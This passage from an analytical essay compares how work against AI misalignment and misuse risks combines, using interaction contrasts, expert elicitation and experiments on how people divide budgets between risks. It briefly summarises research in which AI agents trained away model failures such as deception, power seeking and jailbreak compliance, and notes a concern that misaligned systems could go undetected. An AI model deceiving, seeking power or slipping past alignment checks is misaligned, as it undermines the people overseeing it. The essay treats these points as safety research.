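The interaction contrast for two such techniques has a simple form. Suppose disaster is certain without either technique, the techniques fail with probabilities F1 and F2, and both fail with probability F12. The contrast is then

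(1 − F12) − (1 − F1) − (1 − F2) = −(1 − F1 − F2 + F12),

which is minus the probability that both would have worked. With failure rates of 10%, a second technique adds 10 percentage points if the two never fail together, 9 if they are independent and nothing if they always fail together. The contrasts are −80, −81 and −90 points. Less correlation makes the second technique more useful, but the techniques remain substitutes throughout. Dung and Mai report no measured failure rates, so nobody can calculate a contrast from their table. Even with such rates, it would describe layers of protection against misalignment and leave open how misalignment work affects the value of misuse work.

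*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closer to a test of two routes. Its ten failures include deception and power seeking, which resemble misalignment, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model help with harmful requests. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce one failure at a time in small open-weight models. Each method could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen.

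The agents also worked on all ten failures at once. Twelve agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues report that the agents reliably reduced the ten failures together. In a further run, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best solution scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model.

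The main results don't compare the four conditions (no fix, a jailbreak fix, a deception fix and both) on one model. The single-failure runs used one small model for jailbreaks and another for deception, and scored them on benchmarks. The joint runs used much larger models and scored them with simulated conversations. A difference between the separate and joint results could therefore come from the model or the scoring.

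Researchers could make this comparison by taking the best method for each failure, training copies of the same model with neither method, each one alone, and both, and scoring every copy on both failures. At half an hour per method, training one set of four copies would take only about two hours on one processor. They would need to repeat the test with different random seeds and try both orders of training, because the later method might undo some of the earlier one's effect.

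They would also need a different overall score. For each failure, the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of their progress on several benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues sensibly chose this score to reward methods that improve every benchmark, but it builds in complementarity. Suppose one fix closes 40% of the gap to a perfect score on the first of two benchmarks and does nothing on the second, while another fix does the reverse. The geometric mean is zero with either fix alone and 40% with both, a contrast of +40 points, even though neither fix affects the other. The ordinary average is 20% with either fix alone and 40% with both, so the contrast is zero.

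Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their research system one at a time, in runs on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Without the forum where agents shared results, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature review, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they treat these results as suggestive. Removing one part shows its value when everything else is present. The interaction contrast is the difference between that value and the part's value when a second part is absent, so researchers who already remove safety measures one at a time could often calculate it by adding a condition with both removed.

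### Measures that affect both routes

Spillover occurs when a measure meant for one route changes the risk on another, as monitoring can.

Spillover can look like an interaction between routes. In this example, misalignment and misuse each start at 16% risk, and total risk is the sum of the two. A monitoring project that the funder counts as misalignment work halves both risks, while a filter halves only misuse risk.

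| Condition | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| Monitoring | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| Filter | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| Both | 8% | 4% | 88% |

The filter gains eight points without monitoring and four with it, so the contrast is −4 points. All of the interaction occurs within misuse, although the projects look like work on two routes that are substitutes. Monitoring has already removed some of the misuse risk, which leaves less for the filter to remove. If the two projects had removed fixed amounts of misuse risk, the contrast would have been zero despite the spillover.

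Harmful spillover can look like complementarity. Suppose that training a system to be more obedient halves misalignment risk but raises misuse risk from 16% to 20%, because the system also obeys malicious people. The filter would then remove ten points instead of eight, and the contrast would be +2 points. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can worsen another. They cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt, can reinforce the model's existing misaligned tendencies. In their run on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that made one of the ten failures significantly worse. That is good practice for making a model safer, but studying only the remaining methods would lead to underestimating harmful spillover.

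Researchers can detect spillover by checking whether misuse risk changes when they carry out only the misalignment project. If it does, the contrast still gives the value of adding the filter after that project, but it doesn't identify the combination rule. The contrast may also disappear if the funder chooses a misalignment project without the side effect.

### Asking experts for the four numbers

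Nobody can run a trial in which some worlds end in catastrophe. A funder could ask experts for the four survival probabilities instead, or for the corresponding risks:

1. the overall risk of catastrophe by a given date with neither extra project;
2. the risk if only the misalignment project goes ahead;
3. the risk if only the misuse project goes ahead;
4. the risk if both go ahead.

The questions should describe actual projects, with a budget and a start date, and should state whether other funders may respond. A fifth and sixth question could describe a misuse project twice the size, with and without the misalignment project, to measure diminishing returns. Every expert should answer every question. If one panel estimated the risk with both projects and a more optimistic panel estimated the rest, the difference in optimism would distort the contrast. When the same person answers the first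 four questions, pessimism that adds an equal amount to each answer cancels out.

Rounding errors would be less likely to cancel out. If an expert rounds each answer to the nearest five percentage points, the contrast can be wrong by up to ten points. Even rounding to whole points can produce an error of two points, which is larger than the true contrast for many pairs of independent routes.

Experts may also use a rule of thumb for the last answer. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% with neither project, 15% with the misalignment project and 16% with the misuse project. If they subtract both reductions, they get 11% with both projects, and the contrast is zero because of the arithmetic. If they think in proportions instead, the projects remove a quarter and a fifth of the risk, which leaves 20% × 0.75 × 0.8, or 12%. The contrast is then −1 point, which makes the projects look like substitutes,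 although projects on separate independent routes would be complements. It would help to ask half of the experts for the combined estimate first, and to ask all of them for their reasons.

The wording matters because good news about one route can be evidence about the other. In the earlier example of a possible race between developers, each route has a risk of 10%. An expert who learns that misalignment will not cause a catastrophe should lower their estimate of misuse risk to 7.5%, because the news is evidence against a race. But a project that prevents misalignment without affecting the race leaves misuse risk at 10%. Experts should therefore be asked what would happen if someone carried out the project, not what they would believe if they learned that misalignment would not cause a catastrophe.

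A separate question about overlap provides a check on an expert's answers. If an expert puts misalignment risk at 16% and thinks misuse would have caused a catastrophe anyway in a quarter of those futures, the overlap is 4%. Without spillover, the contrast must be between zero and four percentage points. An answer outside that range means the expert has made a mistake or expects one project to affect both routes. Some experts may be willing to give only relative risks, such as "three quarters of what it would be otherwise". VanderWeele and Knol show that these ratios are enough to find the sign of the contrast, but not its size.

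### From test failures to catastrophe

Experiments on current models can measure some of these quantities better than experts can guess them. They can show whether a deception fix makes a model easier to jailbreak, or whether a second round of training achieves less than the first. How far these findings apply to catastrophe depends on whether the dangerous failures resemble the ones in the tests. Chen and colleagues call their evaluations proxies, and did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that their agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

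Some alignment problems may be impossible to score reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that people and AI agents could both miss systematic errors in some important alignment research tasks, and so become confident in a system that is not aligned. If such errors affected the measurements in all four conditions, the interaction contrast could be precise but measure the wrong thing.

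Benchmarks are also a poor guide to the combination rule. An average of a jailbreak score and a deception score adds the two by construction, so it can't show whether both threaten the same futures. Researchers could learn more by giving a system long tasks and recording whether each run contains a serious failure of each kind, which would measure how often the failures coincide. But the runs in one laboratory share the same developer, laws and competitive pressure, so comparing them would not reveal whether a reckless race would make both kinds of catastrophe likely.

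## Experiments on how people divide effort between risks

Even if experts could supply all four survival probabilities, a funder would still have to decide how to divide the budget. Psychologists have given people exact probabilities and explained how the risks combine, and many participants still chose badly. A funder who spreads money evenly, or always works on the worst route, may therefore be acting out of habit rather than from any belief about diminishing returns or complementarity.

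### Spreading effort too evenly

Elga and colleagues derived the best allocation for independent risks with constant returns, and also tested whether people find it. Participants played the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. They divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. They saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability, and the instructions made clear that returns were constant.

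Mistakes in such a task can greatly reduce the chance of survival. Suppose the chances of surviving the three disasters are 10%, 40% and 70%, and spending the whole budget on one of them would raise its chance by 20, 25 or 20 percentage points respectively. Without any spending, the chance of surviving all three is 2.8%. Spending everything on the first disaster raises it to 8.4%, the best possible result. An even split gives 6.2%, and spending everything on the second disaster, where the percentage-point gain is largest, gives only 4.6%.

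Elga and colleagues used random numbers to create 120 tasks, whose best allocations ranged from nearly even to very lopsided. Each participant did six of the tasks for a flat payment of $3. The analysis covers 2,072 people across three versions of the experiment.

In the first version, participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is zero if one disaster gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same amount. The optimal allocations had a mean entropy of 0.83, about as even as a split of $68 million, $22 million and $10 million. The participants' allocations had a mean of 1.03, about as even as a split of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million.

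Elga and colleagues describe this as a bias in average allocations, and averaging can make people look more even-handed than they are. If half the participants put everything on one disaster and the other half put everything on another, the average would be an even split that nobody chose. But averaging can't be the reason participants also gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues sorted the disasters into six bands by starting survival chance and found that participants gave less than the optimal share to the lowest band and more to each of the next four.

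A simple formula described the participants better than the optimal solution did. It gives each disaster a score,

w_i = −β_s × s_i/(s1 + s2 + s3) + β_a × a_i/(a1 + a2 + a3),

where s_i and a_i are again the starting chance of survival and the addressability, here measured for the whole budget. Each disaster's share of the money is then e^(w_i) divided by the sum of the three such terms. The numbers β_s and β_a are the weights that people give to survival chances and addressability. The best fit to the participants was 0.97 and 2.39, whereas the best fit to the optimal allocations was 3.63 and 2.98. On this measure, participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight it should have had, but gave survival chances only about 27%.

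Elga and colleagues also tested whether participants had misunderstood the goal and tried to maximise the sum of the survival chances, which would mean putting all the money on the disaster with the highest addressability. This model fitted the data poorly, but that doesn't show that participants understood that the chances multiply. Participants who added the chances would also have spread the money if they assumed diminishing returns despite the instructions.

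Two further versions presented the same tasks differently. One gave the chance of avoiding each disaster, both now and if the whole budget went to preventing it. The other also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, such as 2.25 for a rise from 4% to 9%. This gave participants most of the answer, because the disaster with the highest factor should get money first. Neither version helped participants, whose average allocations had a correlation of 0.52 with the optimal allocations in each, compared with 0.74 in the original version.

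Elga and colleagues also found no difference between the mean allocations in the three versions (p = 1.00), but that test couldn't have detected one, because the three shares in every task sum to 100% and so their mean is always a third.

The exclusions are another reason for caution. Elga and colleagues kept only people who finished the experiment and passed a check on their attention and understanding. That left 783 of 1,199 recruits in the first version, 797 of 1,201 in the second and 492 of 1,203 in the version with multiplying factors. Because the exclusions removed 59% of recruits from this last version, those who remained may differ from the people in the other two. All the participants were members of the American public, and Elga and colleagues want to see the study repeated with policymakers.

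The bias does much less harm when every risk is small, as Elga's comments in the online discussion imply. Suppose the survival chances are 90%, 95% and 99%, and the whole budget would add 0.9 percentage points to any one of them. The best plan raises overall survival by 0.85 points and an even split raises it by 0.81, so splitting evenly loses about 4% of the possible gain, compared with about 40% in the earlier example.

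*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports similar errors in a different experiment, with small risks and diminishing returns. Participants earned money over 100 trials, each with an extinction risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10%. If extinction occurred, they lost their whole bonus and could earn no more. Before the draw in each trial, they could spend some of their earnings on safety, and every £0.02 they spent halved the risk on that trial.

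Suppose that extinction would cost a participant £2 in bonus and expected future earnings. Another 2p payment is worth making if it removes more than one percentage point of risk, because 1% of £2 is 2p. Against a 10% risk, successive payments remove 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 points, so the participant should make three. They should make two against a 5% risk and one against a 2.5% risk, so every trial ends with a remaining risk of 1.25%.

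The researchers calculated the best payment for every decision using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last trial. Participants overinvested against small risks and underinvested against larger ones. They also failed to adjust their payments properly as the trials went on, and went extinct more often than they would have with the optimal strategy.

Someone who always made two payments would show the same pattern, paying too much against a 2.5% risk and too little against a 10% risk. Caution alone can't explain the pattern, because a cautious person would pay more against every risk. More likely, people don't adjust their spending enough to the size of the risk, as Elga and colleagues also found.

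### Fixing the weaker part first

Other experiments found the opposite bias. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) ran nine online experiments with 3,653 participants in total. Success always required two independent events, one less likely than the other. Lewis and colleagues call the lower chance the weaker link and the higher chance the stronger link. The chance of success is the product of the two, so this is the independent rule, not the weakest-link rule.

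Suppose success requires two independent events with chances of 20% and 40%, so the overall chance of success is 8%. A participant can raise the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70%. The two options are equally good, because 35% × 40% and 20% × 70% are both 14%. The first improvement is half as large, but it matters twice as often, because it matters only when the 40% event happens, while the second matters only when the 20% event happens.

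In the first study, participants could earn such improvements by typing "ab" repeatedly. For example, typing it 45 times might raise a 40% chance to 50%, or a 20% chance to 25%. A random draw then decided whether they won a bonus of between $0.50 and $1. Participants accepted 59% of the offers to improve the weaker link and only 49% of the equally valuable offers to improve the stronger one. Lewis and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would prefer the larger gain in percentage points.

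The table gives the main results of the six studies in the body of the paper.

| Study | People analysed | What participants decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | Whether to type for an improvement, with equal value on either link | 59% accepted for the weaker link, 49% for the stronger |
| 2 | 248 | The same, but with a more valuable improvement on the stronger link | Acceptance was still 5 to 9 points higher for the weaker link |
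| 3 | 240 | As in Study 1, but with the overall chance of success displayed | Acceptance was 5 points higher for the weaker link |
| 4 | 840 | Which link to improve, or which of two equivalent lotteries to enter | 64% favoured the weaker link when improving, 50% when choosing a lottery |
| 5 | 229 | Which link to make worse | 59% chose to reduce the stronger link |
| 6 | 67 | Which part of an engineering project to improve (managers only) | 87% chose the weaker link |

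In the second study, participants preferred raising the weaker link from 20% to 35% over doing the same work to raise the stronger one from 40% to 74%, even though the first option gives a 14% chance of overall success and the second gives 14.8%. This shows that they weren't favoring the weaker link only to break ties.

Lewis and colleagues explain these choices with a worst-first heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge an improvement mainly by its effect on the biggest obstacle. In a supplementary study, participants wrongly judged that improving the weaker link raised the overall chance of success more. But misjudgement can't be the whole explanation, because some of the bias remained in the third study, where participants could read the overall chance on the screen. Lewis and colleagues think the worst obstacle also provokes a stronger emotional reaction.

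The fourth study gives the best evidence about when the heuristic operates. Some participants chose between raising a 20% chance to 28% and raising a 40% chance to 56%. Others faced the same decision presented as a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 28% and 40% and the other with chances of 20% and 56%. The preference for the weaker link disappeared in the second group. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people compare a project's obstacles when they have to improve it, but compare whole projects when they choose between finished ones.

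This result supports a proposal by Elga and colleagues to show decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of a list of separate projects. Labels alone may not be enough, since showing participants the overall chances in the third study didn't remove the bias. But those participants were still looking at one improvement at a time, and nobody has yet tested complete budgets with labels.

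Participants in these experiments knew that success depended on two independent events, and they accepted about half of the offers to type to improve the more likely one. Under a strict weakest-link rule, they should have rejected all of those offers. Their choices show an exaggerated concern for the worst obstacle, not a belief that other work is useless. A funder who follows the same worst-first heuristic could easily be mistaken for someone who believes in the weakest-link rule.

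Lewis and colleagues also excluded many people. For the second study, they aimed to recruit 600 people and analysed 248, after removing those who failed comprehension questions or answered very quickly. Excluded participants often leaned slightly towards the stronger link, probably because they chose the larger number. When everyone who had failed these checks was included, the bias towards the weaker link was no longer statistically significant in the second and third studies, but it was in the other seven. In the sixth study, the researchers stopped collecting data early because the result was already significant. Stopping early can produce false positives, but it is unlikely to explain a majority as large as 87%.

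### Why the findings conflict

Elga and colleagues found that people do too little about the worst risk, but Lewis and colleagues found that they do too much. Both studies used independent risks and a product of probabilities, so a difference in how the risks combine can't explain the conflicting results.

The findings differ partly because the studies judged participants' choices against different standards. Lewis and colleagues had participants choose between two improvements of equal value, so any consistent preference for the weaker link counts as too much concern for it. Elga and colleagues compared each allocation with an exact optimum. If the optimum is $90 million for the worst disaster and a participant gives it $60 million, the participant has favoured that disaster but still given it too little.

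The kind of decision also matters. Participants who could divide a budget could spend something on every disaster, and an even division gives each of three disasters only a third of the money. Lewis and colleagues' participants couldn't divide their effort between the links. A person who likes balance might therefore equalise the amounts of money in one experiment and try to equalise the chances of success in the other. Elga and colleagues link their result to the habit of spreading investments equally. Lewis and colleagues consider a version of the same habit as a rival explanation for their own result, but doubt that it explains everything, because a preference for balanced chances should also have affected the choice between lotteries.

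The tasks also covered different situations. Lewis and colleagues' example can be treated as a budget problem in which the whole budget could raise either 20% to 35% or 40% to 70%. An even split is then best, and gives 27.5% × 55%, or about 15.1%. An even split is best whenever the two improvements are equally valuable, so a person who always split money evenly would make no mistake in such cases. But in most of Elga and colleagues' tasks, the best allocation was uneven.

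These differences probably don't explain the whole conflict. For the same budget problem, the formula that Elga and colleagues fitted to their first version gives the weaker link about 38% of the money, when it should get half. It predicts a preference for the stronger link, the reverse of what Lewis and colleagues found. The formula came from tasks with three disasters and might not apply to tasks with two. With three disasters, participants have six numbers to weigh and may resort to comparing how many percentage points the money buys. Lewis and colleagues think their inattentive participants did something similar.

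Payment could also matter, because Lewis and colleagues' participants could usually win real money by choosing well, while Elga and colleagues paid everyone the same. Wording is a less likely cause. Lewis and colleagues described chances of success and Elga and colleagues first described chances of disaster, but the bias remained when Elga and colleagues switched to chances of avoiding disaster in later versions.

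The extinction experiment is more consistent with Elga and colleagues, but participants faced one risk at a time and could keep whatever they didn't spend, so they never had to choose which risk to spend money on. The result can't show which bias would affect a funder dividing a fixed budget between several routes.

### Varying the curve and the rule separately

None of these experiments can show whether people confuse diminishing returns with complementarity, because none varies the risk curve and the combination rule separately. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) comes closer to providing an additive comparison. As in Lewis and colleagues' studies, participants make one investment in either of two components, but here the goal is to maximise the number of successes. Raising one component's chance of success from 40% to 70% is then better than raising the other's from 20%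 to 35%, because it adds 0.30 expected successes instead of 0.15.

| Experiment | What effort buys | How results combine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga and colleagues | Constant returns | All three disasters must be avoided | Divide a budget |
| Lewis and colleagues | One fixed improvement | Both events must happen | Usually, whether or where to improve |
| *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* | Each payment halves the risk | One extinction ends the game | How much to pay on each trial |
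| *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* | One fixed improvement | Successes are counted | Which component to improve |

Researchers could use one game and change only the curve or the rule. Comparing results across the rows wouldn't be enough, because the experiments also differ in participants, payments and instructions.

For example, a drum could hold 100 tickets, some of them marked A, B or both. A participant wins £10 if the drawn ticket has no mark. At the start, 40 tickets have an A and 20 have a B, so B is the strong route. In the additive version, no ticket has both marks. In the weakest-link version, all 20 tickets marked B are also marked A. The risk from each letter is the same in both versions, and participants can see how the risks overlap.

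The researchers would vary the curve by changing how many B marks each unit of effort erases. With a straight line, the first unit erases ten marks and the second erases the other ten. With a halving curve, the first erases ten and the second erases five. The table shows how many percentage points each unit adds to the chance of winning.

| Curve and rule | First B unit, with 40 A marks | First B unit, with no A marks | Second B unit, with no A marks |
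|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, additive | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Halving curve, additive | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Straight line, weakest link | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Halving curve, weakest link | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The rule affects only the first column of figures, and the curve affects only the last. A third version could make the risks independent by using two drums and requiring an unmarked ticket from each. The first B unit would then add six points when there are 40 A marks and ten points when there are no A marks.

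Each participant would play one version and name the most they would pay for each of these units. The researchers would then draw a price at random, and the participant would buy the unit at that price if it was no higher than the amount they named. Participants couldn't gain by naming a false amount, because it wouldn't change the price. Raising the chance of winning a £10 prize by ten percentage points is worth £1 on average, but cautious people might name other amounts, so it is more useful to compare the amounts one person names for different units.

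Someone who always adds risks would pay about £1 for the first B unit in the weakest-link version, even though it is worthless while the A marks remain. Someone who follows the worst-first heuristic would pay too little for it in the additive version. Someone who overlooks diminishing returns would pay as much for the second unit as for the first, even on the halving curve.

Participants should also divide a fixed budget of four units, each of which halves the marks of one letter. If they start with 16 A marks and four B marks, the best split is again three units on A and one on B, whichever rule applies. People who choose this split may still name the wrong prices, and the experiment would measure how often they do.

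An experiment could let half the participants divide the budget freely and have the other half choose only one letter to work on. If the first group neglected the more dangerous letter and the second group favoured it, the difference in the kind of decision would explain at least some of the conflict between the findings of Elga and colleagues and those of Lewis and colleagues. The researchers should publish results both for all participants and for those who passed the comprehension checks, since the choice of whom to exclude has already changed the answer once.
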